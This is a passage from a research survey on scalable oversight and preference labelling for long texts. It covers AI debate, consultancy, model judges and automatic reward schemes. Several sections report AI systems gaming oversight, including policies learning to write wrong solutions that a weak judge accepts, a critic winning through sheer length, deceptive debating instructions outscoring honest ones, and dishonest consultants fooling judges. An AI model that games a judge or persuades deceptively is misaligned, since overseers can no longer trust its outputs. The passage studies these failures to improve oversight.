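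Sun and colleagues tested this on coding sessions cut off just before the user gave feedback. In one, the agent's cleanup would have deleted saved data that the user needed. Eight models had to identify the decision that the user should check, and seven did better with the organized record than with the raw one. The best score was only 0.52 out of 1. The benchmark did not include human raters, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest that people might work faster with the organized record without becoming more accurate.

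### Asking people only when the model is unsure

If models are more accurate than hurried raters on most items, a developer could accept the model's confident labels and send people only the rest. Jain and colleagues tried this with the 280 uncertain sentences. When the majority vote of unaided raters replaced the model's labels on these sentences, accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the raters had search results and quotations. Practice may explain some of that last gain, since raters from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, which makes the figures slightly too favourable.

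Having people judge every sentence would have been less accurate. The published figures imply that the model was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences where it was confident, while the raters' majority vote was right on about 82% of them.

The objection is that nobody then sees the model's confident errors. The same figures imply that the model made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on sentences where it was confident, so more than half of its errors would never have reached a person. In the most accurate version, which used aided raters, these confident errors made up about three quarters of the remaining errors.

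Routing also needs a confidence score that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model's confidence did this fairly well across a sample of all the tasks. On the deception tasks, which included records of agents' actions, a wrong answer was about as likely as a right one to have the higher confidence, so recalibrating the score would not have helped. Over all the tasks, routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, which could easily be chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy by almost nine points.

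Some of those items had recognizable features. In one set of conversations, people were better than the model at noticing social manipulation, such as an assistant steering its user towards a researcher's email address, but worse at noticing technical threats, such as suspicious links. Choosing which items to send to people by type could therefore work where choosing them by confidence fails, provided the developer knows in advance which types the model misses.

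Ordinary raters are not accurate enough to find the model's errors by checking a random sample of its confident labels. If the raters' errors on the DeepMind sentences were independent of the model's, the raters and the model would disagree on about 23% of the confident labels, and the model would be right in nearly three quarters of those disagreements. A developer would need gold labels to find the real errors. If a model made confident errors about books at the same rate, one label in 13, readers would spend 1,200 hours on 100 books to find about eight errors.

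## Debate before a judge who has not read the text

A rater who gets help from one model also has to catch that model's mistakes. In a debate, a second model can win by pointing them out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge, who does the rater's job, decides which is right. A debater wins only if the judge picks its answer, so it gains by exposing the other side's false claims. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

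With a long text, the debaters can read all of it while the judge reads only the debate.

### How a debate works

Most experiments on long texts use QuALITY questions, cut from four options to two: the correct answer and a wrong one, usually the most tempting. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a procedure that several later teams adapted:

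1. Each debater, a language model, receives the whole story, the question and the answer it must defend. The judge receives only the question and the two answers.
2. In each of three rounds, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds.
3. The debaters mark their quotations. A program searches the story for the quoted words and labels a quotation as verified only if it finds an exact match. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations.
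4. The judge reads the transcript, which has at most 900 words, and picks an answer.

The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens and take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, or more than nine minutes each, including sessions in which they questioned the models. This saves a modest amount of time for a short story. The saving would be much larger for a novel if the debate stayed as short, but none of these experiments used a text that long.

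A quotation can match the text exactly and still be selective. If a debater quotes a character who is lying, the judge depends on the opponent to point out the lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, the usual comparison for debate. A single consultant has the text and argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but doesn't know whether the assigned answer is right, and a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a policy has learned to convince raters who cannot check its claims. Consultancy is a pessimistic comparison, because an ordinary assistant answers such questions correctly far more than half the time.

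### Arguments that did not help

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers read QuALITY stories and argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three extracts from the story. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts from both sides, and some saw the story, the extracts and the arguments.

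Extracts made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had argued without seeing the other side's case, so Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need replies. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debate with replies, gave judges five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. With only the story and extracts, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also had arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and encouraging judges more strongly to abstain did not reveal a benefit either.

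### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues gave judges no access to the story. Their 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but they lost a few points for each extra round.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancies the researchers examined, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

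The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 wrote the arguments instead. Khan and colleagues regained it with GPT-4-Turbo, generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive. In all of these experiments, the judge could not see the story, and guessing would score 50%.

| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
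| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The samples are small, and Khan and colleagues' human judges answered 47 questions in the test phase. Michael and colleagues added the consultancies and the GPT-4 sessions months after the human debates had begun, and their group of participants changed over time. But both teams found an advantage of about ten points for debate with human judges.

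The results on persuasiveness matter more for training, because a policy trained on judges' decisions learns to persuade judges. Khan and colleagues varied the persuasiveness of debaters and consultants by changing the model and how many candidate arguments it wrote. More persuasive debaters made a model judge more accurate, because skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. The judge became less accurate with more persuasive consultants. According to the researchers, these models had already learned to argue well for true answers, so selecting among candidates mostly improved their arguments for false ones.

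Human judges also had some idea of when they were right. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate judgments made with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. A developer could similarly discard low-confidence labels, though the training set would then contain fewer of the hard comparisons.

### Weaker judges and other subjects

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only models as judges, most of them weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy across nine tasks. In three of the tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could, and judges did better with debate than when answering alone, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest model. In tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, such as mathematics and logic, debate did little or no better than letting the judge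 answer alone.

Every judge did best when it read the article. Khan and colleagues found the same on QuALITY, where a model that could read the story scored 92.5%, higher than people or models scored when judging debates. The case for debate therefore depends on a judge who cannot read the text, such as a person with only ten minutes, and on the developer trusting that judge more than the models that can read it.

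Later work with hidden stories supports the finding about persuasion, though not strongly. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, repeatedly kept the debating instructions that won most often and had a model write variations on them. In one run, instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate judging on new questions (a correlation of 0.89), but that run used only ten questions. In a larger run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two of 20 rounds. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that debaters with the correct answer did better as their general ability increased, while those with the wrong answer did not.

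Two experiments tested people on subjects they might already hold false beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy again did not help. The improvement is large, but 57.6% is still a poor score on a choice between two statements. Among model judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 and appeared to hurt Claude Sonnet 4.

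People can also be swayed by how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about detective stories they had not read. Tactics such as needless jargon and fallacies moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong.

### Why debate began to help

More rounds do not seem to be the reason. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from a second turn, and Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut debates from three turns to one. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Human judges may need a little longer, since Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates judged incorrectly, the judge had stopped after the first round, before either debater could reply.

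Genuine quotations were not new either, because Parrish and colleagues' judges had extracts and could click on them to see the surrounding text. But quotations become essential when the judge cannot read the story. When Khan and colleagues had their models argue without quotations, accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a plot to fit it.

The debaters' skill explains part of the pattern. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new material per round as the human debaters, and judges rated it worse at answering its opponent. Even in the human debates, the debater with the correct answer had failed to make good use of the available evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. But skill explains the earliest results less convincingly. Parrish and colleagues hired professional writers, and a sample of the arguments in the second study received an average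 rating above 7 out of 10.

The judge's access to evidence and the choice of comparison probably matter more. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, judges already had extracts from both sides and some time to read the story, so the experiments measured what arguments add to evidence. In the later experiments, a judge without debaters had no evidence, and a judge with a consultant had evidence chosen to support one answer, so debate supplied the missing evidence as well as the arguments.

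Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these effects with a model judge and hidden QuALITY stories:

| What the judge based its decision on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, read together | 75% |
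| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate came from the judge hearing both sides, even though neither consultant had seen the other's case. Khan and colleagues also removed the arguments, and a model judge did much better with only the debaters' quotations than with quotations and arguments together. This matches what Parrish and colleagues found with people in 2022, and the DeepMind study in which quotations helped raters but reports arguing for opposite verdicts did not.

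Debate on a long text seems to help mainly because two models with opposing aims search the text for evidence. Their arguments may still matter when people start with a false belief, as in the COVID-19 experiment. For a developer collecting labels, though, a cheaper design is worth testing first, in which one model finds the best passages for each response and the rater sees only those.

### From two answers to two summaries

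A QuALITY question has one correct answer, and these experiments mostly used questions on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed. A preference label for two summaries of a novel is a different kind of judgment, because each summary may contain both true and false claims, and both may leave out things that matter.

Debate should catch some of these errors better than checking claims against excerpts does. Suppose a summary contains an invented scene, such as the confrontation between Patricia and June. In a debate, the model defending that summary has access to the whole book, and quoting the scene would help it win. If it can't, the judge has good reason to think the scene was invented.

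Omissions also become easier to find. A debater could quote a page of *A Promised Land* about an event in Obama's presidency, and the judge could confirm in a minute that the summary never mentions it. But each debater will call the other summary's omission serious, and a judge who hasn't read the book would have trouble telling which omitted event matters more to the story.

When a summary has many small errors, a debater may not have room to prove them all. The summaries in *FABLES* contained about 24 claims each, and a debater has 450 words over three rounds. If one summary has four errors and the other has twelve, but each debater has room to prove only three, the judge sees a tie. Longer debates would help, but they would take more of the rater's time.

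People who have read the whole book still disagree about some pairs of summaries, sometimes because neither is better and the choice is a matter of taste, so a debate cannot reveal a single right answer for every pair. Even on QuALITY, Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable 10% of the time. Judges in those cases could try to guess which answer the question's writer intended, but a comparison of two summaries has no intended answer, so the verdict on a close pair may depend mostly on which side argued better.

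In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), models debate whether a summary is faithful to its document. Some start from the position that it is and others that it is not, and a final step assigns a label based on their arguments. All the debaters read the document. The debate assesses only whether one summary is faithful, so checking its completeness or comparing it with a second summary requires another method.

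Assigning one debater to each side also makes the test unlike normal training, where the policy usually gives the answer it rates best. To study the normal case, Kenton and colleagues looked only at consultants who argued for the answer they would have chosen anyway. On the tasks with a hidden article, that answer was right 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 88% without catching any errors. The model judges came close to always agreeing, and were about as likely to agree with a consultant who was wrong as with one who was right.

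An opponent made the judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but also made them reject more right ones. On the hidden-article tasks, overall accuracy was lower with an opponent than without one. Whether to use debate depends on whether accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones does more damage in training.

The trade-off may be avoidable. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the second model agree with the first if it found no fault. In three of five pairings of models, this cut the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy, with little change in how often the judge rejected correct answers. It made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. The tasks were coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. A critic who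 has read the book would always know more than the rater, but the rater could check the criticism only against quotations.

### Training on the judge's decisions

No published work appears to have trained a summarizer, or any other model that responds to long texts, on preference labels from debates. The closest is the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, who used judges' decisions about long stories to train the debaters themselves.

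Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained further on human judges' decisions from the two earlier experiments, so it worked much like a reward model. At each turn, the debater, a small Llama 3 model, wrote two speeches for the same side. The reward r for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it. The researchers then turned each pair of rewards into a preference label:

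P(first speech preferred) = sigmoid(7 × (r₁ − r₂))

If one speech led to 80% confidence and the other to 60%, the label gives the first a 0.80 probability of being better. Ordinary DPO, which would record only that the first speech won, produced weaker debaters.

Training the debaters for two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs, made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although the debaters never received the correct answers. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories. Consultants trained in the same way became more convincing without making the judge any more accurate, and they seemed to quote less. This is good evidence that an opponent changes what a model learns from a judge who cannot see the text. But the labels compared speeches for the same answer, so the model learned to argue about a story rather than summarize it.

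Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to do a task as well as to debate, though the task was mathematics. The model wrote solutions, a critic trained alongside it criticized them, and a weaker model judged. Without the critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With the critic, peak accuracy was two points higher and lasted through much more training.

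The researchers list summarizing long documents and coding agents' records among the tasks that most need this kind of training. In early trials the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, so they limited it to between 50 and 150 words. A critic of a book summary would have to fit its quotations within that limit too.

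## Labels written by a model that reads the long text

Most of the methods so far leave the final choice to a person. A developer can instead give a model the whole text and have it write the preference label. No person then has to read the text, but the model's mistakes enter the training data directly, and only someone who knows the text can find them.

### What developers disclose

Meta's account in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is unusually detailed. Llama 3 can read 128,000 tokens, but it got much worse at long inputs when Meta trained it only on short demonstrations. Meta therefore needed long examples. Because it considered human annotation largely impractical, earlier versions of Llama 3 wrote most of them:

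- For question answering, the model read a random 8,000-token piece of a document and wrote a question and answer about it.
- For summarization, it summarized each 8,000-token piece and then summarized the summaries.
- For code, Meta removed a file that at least five others depended on. The task was to identify those files and write the missing code.

During training, the new model received the whole document, but the summaries it learned to imitate came from a summary tree. If the tree had dropped a clue, the example trained the model to omit it too. Meta found that making these examples 0.1% of the training mix gave the best balance between short and long tasks.

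All of these examples are demonstrations. Meta used only short inputs in its preference training (DPO). This did not harm performance on long inputs if the demonstrations had already made the model good at them, perhaps because DPO involved fewer training steps.

Alibaba's Qwen team made the same choice. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning on long inputs was expensive and that few reward models could score responses to them properly. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), which covers models for inputs of up to a million tokens, adds that human annotation of long tasks can be "expensive and unreliable". Its preference pairs had at most 8,192 tokens, yet training on them raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on long inputs from 7.32 to 8.08, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 8.56 to 8.76. *Instella* (2025) reports that DPO on inputs of at most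 2,000 tokens also improved results on long tasks.

People did label some material that may have been long. To teach Llama 3 to use tools, Meta's annotators compared two possible messages at each step of a conversation, which then continued from the better one. Some of these tasks involved uploaded files. Raters who work this way follow an agent's record as it grows, so they don't have to read it all at the end. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) also describes human preference labels for tool use and uploaded documents, decided by a majority of at least three annotators. Uploaded files vary in length, so these examples don't show that anyone labelled book-length inputs.

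By 2026, a model could choose the preferred response even for inputs of ordinary length. In *Ministral 3* (2026), a reward model compares two responses from the current policy, and training weights each response by the estimated probability that it is preferred.

Companies disclose only part of what they do, so some may have private human labels on long inputs. But the published recipe mostly uses synthetic demonstrations for long inputs and preference labels for short ones. This plausibly works for clarity, tone and following instructions, which matter at any length, but a label on a short input can't correct a policy for leaving out an event on page 300 of a long one.

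### Four scores for each response

*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) creates preference labels for long inputs without human raters. Its judge, Zhipu AI's GLM-4 model, gives each response four scores from 0 to 10, and their average is the reward.

For helpfulness and logicality, the judge receives only the question and the response. It checks for irrelevant material, unmet requests, contradictions and bad arithmetic, and writes a short analysis before giving a score.

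For faithfulness, the judge splits the response into factual statements of about a sentence each. A search tool finds the five most relevant chunks of the document for each statement, at 128 tokens per chunk. The judge then marks statement i as fully supported (aᵢ = 1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0):

faithfulness = 10 × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

A response with six supported statements, one partly supported and one unsupported scores 10 × 6.5 / 8 ≈ 8.1.

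To score completeness, the judge reads the whole document in chunks of 4,096 tokens and extracts whatever is relevant to the question. It then reads all the extracts together and scores how well the response covers them.

For each preference label, the policy writes ten responses to the same question. The response with the highest reward becomes the chosen one, and the one with the lowest the rejected one. Scoring a single response takes tens of calls to the judge.

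The judge covers the whole document but never processes all of it at once. Its faithfulness check uses about 640 tokens of evidence per statement, so it has the same weakness as a person checking claims against excerpts. The completeness check resembles the bottom layer of a summary tree, except that the judge is given the question before it selects what to keep, which is an advantage. This check should work well for a question about when a siege began, but less well for a request to summarize a mystery novel, where the judge could miss clues just as a summary tree does.

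The faithfulness instructions also favour copying. They allow full support only for statements almost identical to part of the retrieved text, so a correct paraphrase may earn only half a point. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied a similar checker on four sets of questions. Among answers to the same question, those that copied more from the source earned more reward, for every model and every set. The paper proposes giving no credit for copied sentences and rewarding or penalizing each sentence separately, so that a good sentence does not raise the reward for a copied one beside it.

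### What the long labels add

Zhang and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on preference labels for documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and compared this with training on labels for short texts. GPT-4o graded the results on LongBench, a set of questions and summarization tasks whose inputs average about 9,000 words.

| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
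| None | 50.1 | 53.8 |
| Short inputs only | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| Long inputs only | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| Both | 57.3 | 58.7 |

The scores without preference data are averages calculated from the three task scores. Labels on short inputs alone gave the Llama model four-fifths of the improvement it got from labels on long ones, which supports what Meta and Qwen reported, but they gave the GLM model less than half. Training on short inputs is therefore a reasonable way to save resources, though it can produce much less improvement.

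A second test shows that a model's faithfulness score can rise even when its responses contain more unsupported facts. After training on the long labels, the supported share of facts in the Llama model's responses rose from 91.9% to 92.9%. But the average number of facts per response also rose, from 21.8 to 32.9, so the number of unsupported facts per response increased from about 1.8 to 2.3. The longer responses may still be better because they cover more, though a user who cares most about avoiding errors might disagree.

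### Agreement with human labels

To test the judge itself, Zhang and colleagues used 464 pairs of responses that people had rated.

| Labelling method | Agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|
| All four scores | 66.2% |
| Without helpfulness | 63.1% |
| Without logicality | 62.3% |
| Without faithfulness | 57.8% |
| Without completeness | 57.8% |
| A reward model that never saw the document | 58.3% |
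| GLM-4 reading the document and comparing the responses directly | 57.1% |

Giving GLM-4 the entire document, which fit in its input, and asking it to choose the better response was no more effective than using a reward model that had not seen the document. Breaking up the judgment with the four-part procedure worked better, and most of the improvement came from the two scores that depend on the document.

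Still, the procedure's labels differed from people's on one pair in three. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 65% agreement is enough to guide training. The labels they trained on were probably more accurate than this test suggests, because the best and worst of ten responses should be easier to tell apart than an ordinary pair. GLM-4 also dates from 2024, and current models read long texts far better.

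The quality of the human labels is hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues write that they rated the responses manually but don't report who did it, how long it took, whether the raters read the documents or how often two raters agreed. The 464 pairs come from only 50 questions, about nine pairs per question, on documents averaging about 35,000 words. At the reading speed that Bowman and colleagues assume, one person could read all 50 documents in roughly 90 to 180 hours. Gold labels were therefore feasible, but the paper doesn't confirm that these labels met that standard. If the raters only skimmed, some of the disagreements may be their mistakes.

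In a separate comparison of the Llama model before and after training, two of the paper's authors, who knew the test questions well, judged anonymized responses. They preferred the trained model's response on 54% of questions and the earlier model's on 8%, with the rest tied. Before choosing, they rated each response on the same four criteria the judge used, so a quality that the criteria leave out would have had little influence on either the training or the human check.

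### A test for reward models on long inputs

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing reward models can compare responses to long inputs. They focused on generative reward models, which write a verdict and an explanation. Older reward models, which they call discriminative, return only a number.

In a first experiment, four open models chose between two answers, with 150 test items at each input length. Most did well on inputs below 1,000 tokens, and one was almost perfect on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, and they did not reliably recover on longer inputs. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens.

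A model that can't tell which answer is better should still score about 50% by guessing. Scores can fall further because the test counts an answer in the wrong format as an error. If a model gives a usable verdict in a share v of cases and is right in a share a of those,

measured accuracy = v × a

With v at 0.6 and a at 0.7, the result is 42%, although the model's usable verdicts are well above chance. A score of zero almost certainly means the model failed to produce usable verdicts. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such failures are when the responses are long. Three models trained specifically as judges gave invalid output in 8% to 69% of cases when choosing the best of several responses, and in 47% to 74% when scoring them one at a time.

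The full benchmark, Long-RewardBench, has 1,000 pairs and 900 rankings of two to four responses, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Reward model | Pairs correct | Average with rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 41% | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 61% | 43.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (discriminative) before training | 72% | 50.1 |
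| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (discriminative) after training | 72% | 52.4 |

The percentages for pairs are calculated from the results for each task. Tang and colleagues emphasize that their trained 8-billion-parameter model slightly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models available. But a discriminative model of the same size did better than both without their training. It only returns a number, so it cannot get the format wrong, which suggests that the other models' poor results are probably largely due to how they gave their answers.

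Even the chance level is uncertain. It is 37.5 if a ranking counts only when every response is in the right place. But the paper's appendix describes a rule that gives credit for each response in its correct position. Under that rule, guessing would average about 43, and the trained Qwen3-8B would barely beat it.

Another problem is that no person chose the gold labels. An automatic metric scored each response against a reference answer. For summaries, this was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words appear in the same order in both texts, so a faithful summary in fresh wording can lose to a worse one that shares more phrases with the reference. To make one response clearly worse, Tang and colleagues often cut part of the document or added distracting text before a model wrote that response. That should make many labels correct, but a judge may be able to spot some of the bad responses without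 reading the document.

The results by length look odd for the same reason. Gemini's accuracy on pairs rose from 49% at 8,000 tokens to 81% at 128,000. Longer inputs are unlikely to be easier to judge, so the mix of tasks and the quality of the labels probably matter more than length. The benchmark is good evidence that some open judges broke down on long inputs in 2025, but weak evidence of how often a strong model agrees with a careful reader.

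### Judging a short text and training on a long one

Tang and colleagues also needed reliable labels to train their own reward models, without trusting any model to judge a 128,000-token input. They used short-to-long construction:

1. Find the few chunks of the document that matter for the question.
2. Give only those chunks to a strong model and have it judge the response.
3. Put the discarded chunks back until the input reaches the desired length.
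4. Train the reward model to reach the same judgment from the long input.

In a second stage, several strong models score each response separately, and the majority decides which is better. Tang and colleagues drop cases without a clear majority. They then train the reward model to prefer explanations that match the majority verdict over those that contradict it.

The method assumes that someone can identify the important chunks in advance and that nothing in the rest of the document would change the verdict. Both assumptions are reasonable for a question about a contract's expiry date, if no later amendment changes it. They fail for a summary of a novel, where the whole text matters. In the training data for summaries, Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by marking one passage inside a long text and having the reward model judge a summary of that passage alone. This usefully teaches the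 reward model to ignore irrelevant text, but does not train it to judge whether a summary of the whole document is complete.

Tang and colleagues tested a trained reward model by having it pick the better of two responses, then trained models on the responses it picked. This raised a Llama model's average score on a set of long tasks from 35.0 to 35.9, while using the original reward model to pick lowered it to 34.6. Qwen3-8B gained only 0.2 points.

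*LongPO* (2025) uses the same idea without a judge. A model writes a question about a piece of a long document, up to 32,000 tokens long, then answers it once from the piece and once from the whole document. The answer from the piece becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected one. This produced 45,000 training examples of up to 128,000 tokens for one model, and smaller sets with examples of up to 512,000 tokens.

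The label is correct if the rest of the document only distracts the model. But if a later chapter contradicts the piece, the answer based on the whole document could be better, which would make the label backwards. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) applies LongPO to long PDF files, and a similar method exists for video.

The method also works for demonstrations. In *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025), a model writes long background text around an existing short question and answer. Training on these examples worked almost as well as training on human-annotated long examples. If people wrote or checked the short question and answer, their work can carry over to the longer version.

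### Agreement on shorter texts

*OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports much better agreement between a model and people. OpenAI's o3 compared pairs of responses for hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and, where relevant, citation of sources. It judged every pair three times, and the majority verdict became the label. The researchers collected 33,000 training labels this way.

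They then hired people who had studied journalism to judge 100 pairs from each of three tasks. The majority vote of three annotators agreed with o3 on 77% of answers based on web pages, 83% of restaurant descriptions and 82% of news summaries, or 81% overall. That is more often than people agree with one another on Reddit summaries, although a majority vote on both sides removes some of the noise.

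The paper's inputs are short compared with a book or a case file, although it describes its subject as long-context generation. They include BBC news articles and structured records about restaurants, and the reward model was trained on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens. Annotators could read everything, so their labels are trustworthy, but for the same reason we can infer little about a 400-page novel from the 81% figure.

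The reward model matched o3's labels on 85.9% of new pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model. If its disagreements with o3 are independent of o3's disagreements with people, it would match people about 72% of the time:

0.859 × 0.81 + 0.141 × 0.19 ≈ 0.72

After a policy was trained with this reward model, o3 also preferred its responses to the original policy's 88% of the time. But o3 had written the labels, so this mostly shows that the policy learned o3's preferences. A comparison judged by humans would be more convincing.

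### Questions with checkable answers

Developers can avoid preference labels by training on questions with known short answers. A judge then only has to compare each response with the correct answer, which takes a few seconds however long the document is. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), for example, instructs its judge to look only at the final answer and ignore the reasoning.

Peng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping*, created such questions from Wikipedia. Software extracted facts from many articles, linked them into a network, and followed paths of 2 to 30 links through it. A model turned each path into a question, replacing some names and dates with vaguer descriptions. Automatic checks removed a question if a model could answer it without the documents, if its answer was 20 words or longer, or if its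 answer changed when irrelevant documents were added. This left 14,577 questions with up to 288,000 tokens of text. For training, the team kept the 2,012 that a small model answered correctly in 25% to 75% of its attempts.

The reward is 1 if the answer matches the correct one exactly or if a model judges the two equivalent. A response with nine good steps and one bad one gets the same penalty as a wild guess, so Peng and colleagues reduce the penalty for good steps in wrong responses. For example, if a judge considers a step valid and the step's similarity to a reference solution is 0.8, it receives 20% of the usual penalty.

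A model can answer correctly without using the document properly. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding answers alone made a 1.7-billion-parameter model more accurate, but its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward model that checked each reasoning step against the text improved both accuracy and faithfulness. *LongRLVR* (2026) and *LongR* (2026) also reward models for finding useful evidence. The quality of the questions still matters. In *LongRLVR*, one model both wrote 46,000 question-answer pairs and judged whether they were correct.

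These methods suit dates, names, calculations and chains of facts. They do not replace preference labels for the tasks that made those labels necessary, such as summarizing *Pride and Prejudice*, because no 20-word answer can serve as the gold label for a summary of the novel.

### What people still contribute

| Method | How it decides which response is better | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
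| Llama 3's preference training | Human choices on short inputs | The preference labels |
| LongReward | Four scores from GLM-4 | The criteria and 464 pairs for testing |
| LongRM | Strong models judge the important chunks | The criteria |
| LongPO | The answer from the shorter input wins | The rule |
| OpenGenAlign | Majority of three verdicts from o3 | The criteria and a check of 300 pairs |
| Peng and colleagues | Comparison with a known answer | The source articles and the question design |

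People also influence the labels indirectly, because developers usually train the judge models on human preferences. Those preferences are mostly about texts short enough for raters to read, so a judge may score a novel by standards learned from news articles and chat.

Cost is the main reason to accept this. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) compared human and model-written preference data at equal cost. Model-written data gave good results for as little as $200 to $400. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and did not match it on summarization at any budget tested. Human labels would cost far more for book-length inputs, which should widen the gap if the model's labels remain as good.

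It is an open question whether they remain as good, and a fairly small number of gold labels could answer it. At four hours per label, 1,000 labels from people who had read the whole book would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work. A large developer could easily afford that, but none appears to have published such a set.

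## Preference labels for long video

A rater needs to know what happens in a film to judge an answer about it, just as with a novel, but video offers fewer shortcuts. Raters can search a book for a name, but they can search a film only if it has a transcript, and then only for what is spoken. If they skip ahead, they miss whatever happens in between, and whether an answer is right often depends on the order of events or how long they last.

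### The cost of watching

If raters watch a one-hour video once for every label, 10,000 labels take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's full-time work. More generally,

hours of watching = labels × video length / (labels per viewing × playback speed)

If raters give three labels per viewing, as OpenAI's raters did for each book passage, the total falls to about 3,300 hours. Collecting ten labels per viewing at one and a half times normal speed would take about 670 hours, but the labels would cover only 1,000 videos, and a rater making the tenth comparison would have to remember details seen an hour earlier.

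These numbers are large, but watching a one-hour video takes a twelfth as long as reading a book. It is therefore more practical to have raters watch a whole video than read a whole novel before labeling. Even so, most of the methods below use no human viewers.

### What falls between the frames

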